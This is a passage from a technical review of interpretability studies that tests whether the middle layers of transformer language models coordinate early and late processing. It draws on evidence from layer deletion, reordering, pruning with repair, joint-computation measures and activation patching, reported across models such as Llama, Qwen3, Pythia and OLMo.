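Given normalisation, we'd expect the length changes to fail. The test may also be weak, because the average states for different months could have nearly the same length. Haim and McNamee explain the result differently. They write the output as softmax(W · h) and conclude that the norm controls the prediction's confidence. But their formula leaves out the final normalisation, which removes any such effect.

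Replacing the direction of the input token's state failed at every layer, even though shifting the state had worked in the early ones. This is hard to interpret, but the likely reason is that the shift keeps most of the token's own state, while the replacement overwrites everything except its length. The failure can't mean that direction is unimportant in the later layers, because later parts of the network mainly use direction.

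### Whether a hand-over is balancing

Evidence that layers work in distinct stages, rather than by gradual refinement, would support a hand-over between early and late processing. But most of the transitions come after the network's midpoint, and their depth depends on what researchers measure.

| Study | Model | Change | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta, Yeung and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | Determiners reach the top | About 16% |
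| Gupta, Yeung and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | Nouns, verbs and adjectives reach the top | Close to 63% |
| Wendler and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | English version of the answer appears | About 51% |
| Wendler and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Output language takes over | About 89% |
| *Darkness Visible* | 12-layer model | Accuracy rises fastest | 58–83% |
| Haim and McNamee | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Changing the prediction becomes more effective | About 67% |

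The two accounts are also partly compatible, since useful updates can occur at every layer while the kind of work changes with depth. One proposal of this kind, based partly on experiments that remove layers, divides processing into four stages. The evidence favours this mixture over a strict version of either account.

In a hand-over, later layers continue from what earlier layers have produced, which doesn't require the middle layers to balance early and late processing by adjusting how much each contributes. If the middle layers did balance them, we would expect their updates to compensate for a disturbance, for instance by reducing what the early layers had written after a researcher doubled it. None of these lens studies tested for such compensation.

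A looser meaning of balancing would fit better. The middle phase that Wendler and colleagues describe could count as mediation, because it represents a meaning that late layers then turn into words. But nothing connects this phase to a norm peak. The logit lens can't detect norm peaks, and Haim and McNamee were able to change the prediction in the late layers without changing the norm.

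## What removing, skipping and reordering layers shows

The balancing claim's remaining premise is that early and late processing can't meet without the middle layers. If so, removing those layers should do more damage than removing other layers.

Researchers can rearrange a trained model in several ways without changing its weights. Here, g₁(h) and g₂(h) are the updates that two adjacent layers compute from a state h.

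| Change | State after the two layers |
|---|---|
| None | h + g₁(h) + g₂(h + g₁(h)) |
| Delete the earlier layer | h + g₂(h) |
| Swap the layers | h + g₂(h) + g₁(h + g₂(h)) |
| Run them in parallel | h + g₁(h) + g₂(h) |

Deleting a layer removes its update and changes the input to every later layer. Running two layers in parallel keeps both updates, but the later layer's input no longer includes the earlier layer's update.

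### One layer at a time

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models on a million tokens from The Pile, deleting each layer in turn and swapping each pair of adjacent layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-1 accuracy, a measure of how often the highest-scoring token is correct.

Deleting or swapping layers did the most damage at the ends of the network and the least in the middle. Deleting or swapping the first layer left predictions close to random in every model. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models, though GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Results on three standard benchmarks followed the same pattern.

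The simplest form of the prediction fails, because removing middle layers harms a model least. But removing one layer is a mild test, since a single layer is 8 per cent of the smallest GPT-2 and 2 per cent of GPT-2 XL. A model that keeps 72 per cent of its accuracy has also still lost more than a quarter of it.

The damage from removing the first layer may also reveal little about what that layer computes. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding, which converts tokens into the form that all later layers use. Without it, those layers receive input unlike any they received in training. A layer can therefore be indispensable because it produces the format later layers need, even if it does not balance early and late processing or do other complicated work.

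### Four proposed stages

From these results and several others, Lad and colleagues propose that a model processes text in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out meanings in context | Classifiers identify word senses best in the middle layers |
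| Prediction ensembling | Turn meanings into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Rule out unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens multiply near the end |

The word-sense classifiers predicted whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. They were most accurate in the middle layers, where logit-lens predictions were still very uncertain. Token-promoting neurons are most common about 85 per cent of the way through the model, and token-suppressing neurons outnumber them in the last few layers.

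Lad and colleagues tested the last stage by taking blocks of five layers and running each layer twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of the network made the final predictions more certain, and repeating layers about 80 to 90 per cent of the way through improved benchmark scores. Greater certainty alone can't raise accuracy, so the repeated layers must also have corrected some answers.

The change from building features to forming predictions closely resembles the meeting point in the balancing claim and begins at about the right depth. Yet deleting a layer there does little harm. Lad and colleagues suggest that the residual stream lets several computations reach the output by different paths, so no single layer is essential. They also warn that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer may take part in several.

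In all 16 models they examined, the L2 norm or a similar measure of the MLP's output rises towards the final layers, which they interpret as a larger contribution to the residual stream. One of the 16 is Llama 3.2 3B, which may be the model behind the reported L1 peak. There could still be a smaller peak earlier, but the late rise suggests that the largest updates are probably not in the middle.

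### Reordering and parallel running

If middle layers passed intermediate results to one another in a strict sequence, changing their order should ruin the predictions. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) found that the middle layers of trained models are surprisingly uniform, while the lowest and final layers differ from them. Order matters for some tasks, but on others the models tolerated skipping layers, reordering them or running them in parallel.

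*Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) reports that intermediate layers depend loosely on one another, based on experiments that shuffled, merged or pruned them. Shuffling the early layers or the last two raised perplexity considerably. Running long stretches of layers in parallel gave similar results to shuffling them. Running consecutive layers in pairs worked fairly well, but groups of three performed worse.

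Two adjacent layers can run in parallel without much harm only if g₂(h) is a good substitute for g₂(h + g₁(h)), which means the second layer's update depends little on the first's. If middle layers can run this way, that counts against a fixed chain in which each layer needs the output of the one just before it. Each layer could still depend on results from much earlier in the network, which h already contains.

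### Removing a quarter of the layers or more

Pruning studies remove whole blocks, which makes it harder for the remaining layers to compensate. Two 2024 studies drew attention to how many deep layers a model could lose. ShortGPT, a method by Men, Xu and colleagues, removes the layers whose output is most similar to their input. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues looked for the block whose input and output are most similar, and also tried the simpler rule of removing the deepest layers except the last.

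The simple rule worked badly on its own. As the researchers removed more layers, accuracy on question answering fell quickly to near chance and next-token loss rose steeply. Performance recovered after they "healed" the model with a small amount of further training. They take this as strong evidence that the extra training repairs the mismatch left by the removed block and doesn't teach the model new knowledge.

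The deep layers are similar, with the clear exception of the last. Blocks that include the last layer change the state almost as much as any block in the network, so both studies leave the final conversion to an output largely intact.

In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) retested ShortGPT's choice of layers on newer models. After removing the layers, they fitted a linear map to approximate what those layers would have contributed. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

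| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity | Five tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13.7 | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 39.4 | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 of 32 | 94.0 | 46.8% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | None | 15.0 | 73.0% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 10 of 40 | 48.2 | 49.2% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15 of 40 | 266.4 | 37.7% | 24.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B answers MMLU questions almost as well after a quarter of its layers, mostly deep ones, are removed, although its perplexity nearly triples. Qwen3 14B loses more accuracy, and with 15 layers removed it scores close to chance on every test. Guessing would give 25 per cent on MMLU and an average of 35 per cent on the five tests.

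### When the middle layers turn out to matter

The same paper has the best pruning evidence in favour of the middle layers. Su and colleagues also searched for the layers whose removal raises perplexity least, and found them in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. Removing a quarter of Llama's layers this way gave a perplexity of 22.6, much better than ShortGPT's 39.4, but MMLU accuracy fell to 27.0 per cent, just above chance. In Qwen3 14B, perplexity was 21.9 and MMLU accuracy 24.7 per cent.

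Pruning left the models able to answer in the multiple-choice format but removed what they needed to select the correct answer. They still put 80 to 93 per cent of their probability on the four answer letters, and none gave the same letter for more than 56 per cent of the questions.

When Su and colleagues searched for the layers that matter least to MMLU scores, rather than to perplexity on ordinary text, their method removed deep layers. Llama then scored 67.6 per cent without a quarter of its layers, and Qwen3 14B scored 75.1. Perplexity had therefore not shown how much the middle layers matter for knowledge questions.

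This supports part of the premise, since two models depend on their middle layers for an important ability, but it doesn't show that those layers balance early and late processing. They might store facts, which would also make them essential for MMLU and nearly irrelevant to predicting the average word of a Wikipedia article. Not all models follow the pattern. In Gemma 3 4B, removing the 8 of 34 layers that ShortGPT chose lowered MMLU accuracy from 60.6 to 24.1 per cent.

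### How layers cover for one another

A small loss from deleting one layer may mean that its neighbours supply much the same thing. Removing the neighbours as well would then cost more than the separate losses suggest. If removing either of two groups of layers raises the loss by 0.1, but removing both raises it by 0.5, the interaction is

0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3

Su and colleagues divided four models into groups of two layers and tested every combination of up to six removed groups, or up to four in the largest model. Counting versions with and without repair, they tested about 53,000 pruned models. Three to five groups in each model, usually the earliest, were critical, meaning that removing one of them more than doubled perplexity.

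Among the other groups, the interaction was positive and weakened with distance, to nearly zero for groups more than about ten layers apart. When four or more groups were removed, the least harmful choice always left gaps in two or three separate places. Removing one continuous block instead gave a perplexity 18 to 588 per cent higher.

Removing scattered layers thus harms a model far less than removing a continuous stretch, as we'd expect if neighbouring layers can compensate for each other's removal. This explanation is uncertain, though. Neighbours that compute similar updates had larger interactions in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama, but this link was weak in Qwen3 14B and absent in Gemma. Later layers didn't seem to restore the missing update either.

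Removing six groups, or 12 of Llama's 32 layers, gave a perplexity of at best 84.2 without linear repair and 35.1 with it. Under repair, the best choice removed one block plus a shorter run elsewhere. Since the intact model's perplexity is 13.7, a single linear map can replace much of what a run of neighbouring layers does together, but far from all of it.

### Damage that appears only in longer answers

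In most of these tests, the model scores given answers or predicts one token at a time. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and compared such likelihood tests with tests in which the model writes out its answer.

When MMLU answers were scored by likelihood, removing layers hurt performance mainly if they were among the earliest. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle or deep layers also caused substantial drops. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description, removing early layers lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, while removing middle or late layers hardly changed it. In Llama 3.1 8B, looking up a value by its key also depended almost entirely on the first few layers.

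Removing layers affected mathematical reasoning very differently. On GSM8K, grade-school word problems that the models solved step by step, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3 8B could lower accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Within layer 35, removing certain single attention heads lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most heads made little difference. A model that tolerates many deletions can therefore still depend on a few layers.

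Errors compound over longer answers, which explains part of the contrast. If a deletion caused a mistake at 1 per cent of tokens and every mistake spoiled the solution, a one-token answer would be right 99 per cent of the time, but a 100-token answer only 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). So a drop in the accuracy of generated answers doesn't by itself show that a layer has a special role in reasoning. But compounding alone doesn't explain why three layers stand out from the others.

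The location of these layers doesn't fit the balancing claim. Qwen3 8B has 36 layers, so layers 6, 23 and 35 lie at roughly 17, 64 and 97 per cent of depth, and only layer 23 is near the middle. Song, Wang and colleagues also describe the pattern inconsistently, emphasizing middle and deep layers in one place but shallow and middle layers for Llama solving the same problems. The safest reading is that reasoning depends on particular layers at several depths, and that these layers differ between models.

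### Measuring what layers compute only together

The middle layers might coordinate early and late processing as a group, with no single layer indispensable. Testing this requires a measure of what layers do jointly. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, define one for sets of two to six adjacent layers. For a pair, it is the change in the later layer's update that results from what the earlier layer wrote:

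U = g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

Suppose the state is the single number 1 and the earlier layer adds 2, making it 3. The later layer adds 4 when it receives 3, but would have added only 1 if it had received the original 1. The joint component is 4 − 1 = 3. If the later layer added the same amount in either case, the joint component would be zero, however large that amount was.

For three layers, the measure has to exclude effects that need only one or two of them. Write F₁₂ for the state after running only layers 1 and 2, and so on, with F₀ for the untouched state. Then

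U₁₂₃ = F₁₂₃ − F₁₂ − F₁₃ − F₂₃ + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ − F₀

Let the state start at 0 and let layers 1 and 2 each add 1. If layer 3 adds 10 only when both have run, the three layers together produce 12 and

U₁₂₃ = 12 − 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 0 = 10

If layer 3 instead adds 5 for each earlier layer that has run, the three again produce 12, but now

U₁₂₃ = 12 − 2 − 6 − 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 0 = 0

In the second case, layer 3 uses both earlier results, but separately, so no part of its update depends on all three layers.

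Finally, Kim and Lim divide the length of U by the length of the last layer's actual update. This ratio would be 1 in the example where U₁₂₃ is 10. It can exceed 1 because U combines updates from several runs with some layers missing, so it is not a share of the update.

A norm peak can occur without joint computation of this kind. If the earlier layer only scales up the residual stream, normalisation removes the change and U is zero.

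### How coordination grows in training

Kim and Lim applied the measure to training checkpoints of five Pythia models, OLMo 1B and Amber 7B. The table gives average values at the first and last checkpoints they used. The first checkpoint is the untrained model for Pythia and the earliest available one for OLMo and Amber.

| Model | Two layers | Three layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
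| Pythia 6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber 7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

The values rose in all 35 combinations of model and number of layers. In Pythia 1.4B they stayed near their starting level for the first 2.1 billion tokens and then climbed, so the dependence comes from training rather than from stacking layers.

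The large values for six layers combine 32 versions of the last layer's update, most of them computed with earlier layers missing. If those 32 vectors had equal length and were unrelated, their combined length would be √32, or about 5.7, times that of one. Some of the growth may therefore reflect how erratically a trained layer responds to states that did not occur in its training. Kim and Lim acknowledge that removing layers creates such artificial states.

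They also subtracted the joint component from the stream and let the rest of the model run. In all 35 combinations, this raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. For three layers in Pythia 6.9B, subtracting the joint component multiplied perplexity by 809, while subtracting the random vector doubled it. The differences were small in Amber 7B, where the factors for four layers, for example, were 1.1 and 1.04.

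This shows that the joint component lies along directions the model uses. A random vector has little overlap with those directions, so it is a weak control. Subtracting a piece of the same length from the last layer's remaining update would be a fairer comparison.

For two layers, subtracting the joint component leaves h + g₁(h) + g₂(h), the same output as running them in parallel. Kim and Lim report that this subtraction multiplies perplexity by between 2.3 and 218, whereas *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* reports success with running pairs of intermediate layers in parallel. The two results are compatible if most of the damage comes from early pairs.

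### Where the coordination is

Much of the coordination is in early pairs. In Pythia 410M, it becomes concentrated in a band of layers shortly after the start of the network. Kim and Lim then removed the blocks of consecutive layers with the lowest and highest joint components. The table lists the removed layers and the resulting perplexity for blocks of four.

| Model | Number of layers | Intact | Least coordinated block | Most coordinated block |
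|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 34.7 | 18–21: 155.6 | 5–8: 15,978 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 30.4 | 7–10: 130.8 | 2–5: 5,536 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 26.1 | 16–19: 137.4 | 1–4: 7,915 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 22.0 | 13–16: 50.8 | 2–5: 1,119 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 19.3 | 22–25: 39.7 | 3–6: 8,146 |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | 24.4 | 7–10: 173.8 | 1–4: 2,866 |
| Amber 7B | 32 | 11.0 | 3–6: 40.7 | 27–30: 44.9 |

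In six of the seven models, the most coordinated block is in roughly the first third of the network, and removing it severely damages the model's predictions. In three of those six, Pythia 1B, Pythia 2.8B and OLMo 1B, the least coordinated block is in the middle. The balancing claim would lead us to expect nearly the opposite. In the seventh model, Amber, the most coordinated block is near the end, and removing it does about as much damage as removing the least coordinated block.

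The measure is an imperfect guide to which layers can be removed with little harm, because a layer can contribute a lot without depending on its neighbours. Across blocks of two, three and four layers, removing the least coordinated block did less harm than removing the most coordinated one in 19 of 21 comparisons. In Pythia 1B, however, the least coordinated pair was layers 1 and 2, and removing it raised perplexity to 233, compared with 91 after removing the most coordinated pair.

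The much simpler method of choosing which blocks to remove by how similar their layers' states are gave a lower perplexity than choosing by coordination in 14 of the 21 comparisons. It did badly on Amber, where removing the most similar pair gave a perplexity of 55.7, compared with 23.8 for removing the least coordinated pair. Across all seven models, layers with more similar states tended to have weaker joint components, but the relationship was not strong.

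Kim and Lim leave two causal explanations open. Training may organize layers into joint computation, which then lets the model express more complex functions, or the model may first need several steps to solve hard prediction problems, with coordination as a by-product. They say that separating these explanations would require varying how many steps a task needs, or tracking when abilities and coordination appear during training.

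The measurements covered only adjacent layers, but middle layers that balance early and late processing would link layers that are far apart. A direct test would apply the same formula to sets such as layers 3, 16 and 30 of a 32-layer model. If the middle layers mediate, these sets should have larger joint components than similar sets without a middle layer.

### Alternating layers in a 70B model

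Another possible sign of coordination comes from *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025). Bogdan gave Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B short texts such as "A church and organ", then trained classifiers to judge from each layer, for example, whether two things are related or whether an analogy is valid.

In the 28-layer model, features of single objects were clearest in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and analogies among four objects in layers 10 to 15. The middle layers of this model therefore seem to combine features from earlier layers, which is consistent with a feature-building stage.

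Bogdan noticed that from about layer 40 to layer 70 of the 80-layer model, the attention outputs of successive layers alternate between revealing the relation clearly and revealing it poorly. Each layer-to-layer change in accuracy had an average correlation of −0.33 with the next change, so a fall tended to follow a rise. He suggests that adjacent layers coordinate what they specialize in.

That correlation is weak evidence. If accuracy at each layer were a random number, an especially high value would usually fall between two lower ones, and successive changes would have a correlation of −0.5, close to the smaller model's −0.41.

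The same layers were high or low in different experiments, which is more telling. The patterns of change had an average correlation of 0.31 across experiments in the large model but only 0.06 in the small one. This suggests that neighbouring attention parts in the large model have stable differences in what they add to the stream. But these differences could arise without coordination if each layer acquired its own specialty independently. A better test of coordination would be to remove one layer and check whether its neighbours change what they add.

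### Readable early, effective late

In one case, intervening on a model's states rather than its layers showed a clearer role for the middle layers. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how Llama 3.3 70B represents the expertise of its conversation partner. The model played both speakers in 28 discussions about planning research, as characters ranging from a high-school student to a professor. The characters never stated their credentials, so their expertise showed only in how they wrote.

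A classifier identified the partner's level of expertise, out of four, with 79 per cent accuracy at layer 8 of 80, but its accuracy was near chance (25 per cent) by layer 40. To find out where the information has an effect, Okamoto and Sarti took pairs of conversations that differ in the partner's expertise. At one layer, they added the difference between the two states to the state in the target conversation. They then used a second classifier near the end of the network to measure how much of the change carried through, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full effect).

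| Layer of the change | Effect near the output |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 |
| 36 | 0.86 |
| 40 and later | Above 0.90 |

Changing expertise at the layer where it is easiest to read thus has almost no effect, while a change near the midpoint carries through almost completely. Random vectors of the same length did not produce this pattern. The finding illustrates a general problem with inferring a layer's role from recorded activations, whether with a classifier or a norm.

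As in the experiments with multiple-choice questions and months, the transition looks like information moving between tokens. The added difference changes only the position just before the model's reply, so adding it in an early layer has little effect if later layers still have to collect the evidence from the partner's messages.

It is less clear that the change affects what the model writes. The effect score comes from a classifier in late layers, where Okamoto and Sarti find little readable information about expertise. The score may therefore partly measure whether the state resembles the other conversation in general. Late changes replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, but the probability distributions differed by only about 10⁻⁸ on standard measures, so the replaced tokens must already have had almost no probability.

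Okamoto and Sarti connect the transition to the midpoint change that Lad and colleagues describe, but note that their own results cover one model and 28 synthetic conversations. They did not remove the layers around the transition. The model might make the transfer without those layers if other layers could collect the same information from the partner's messages.
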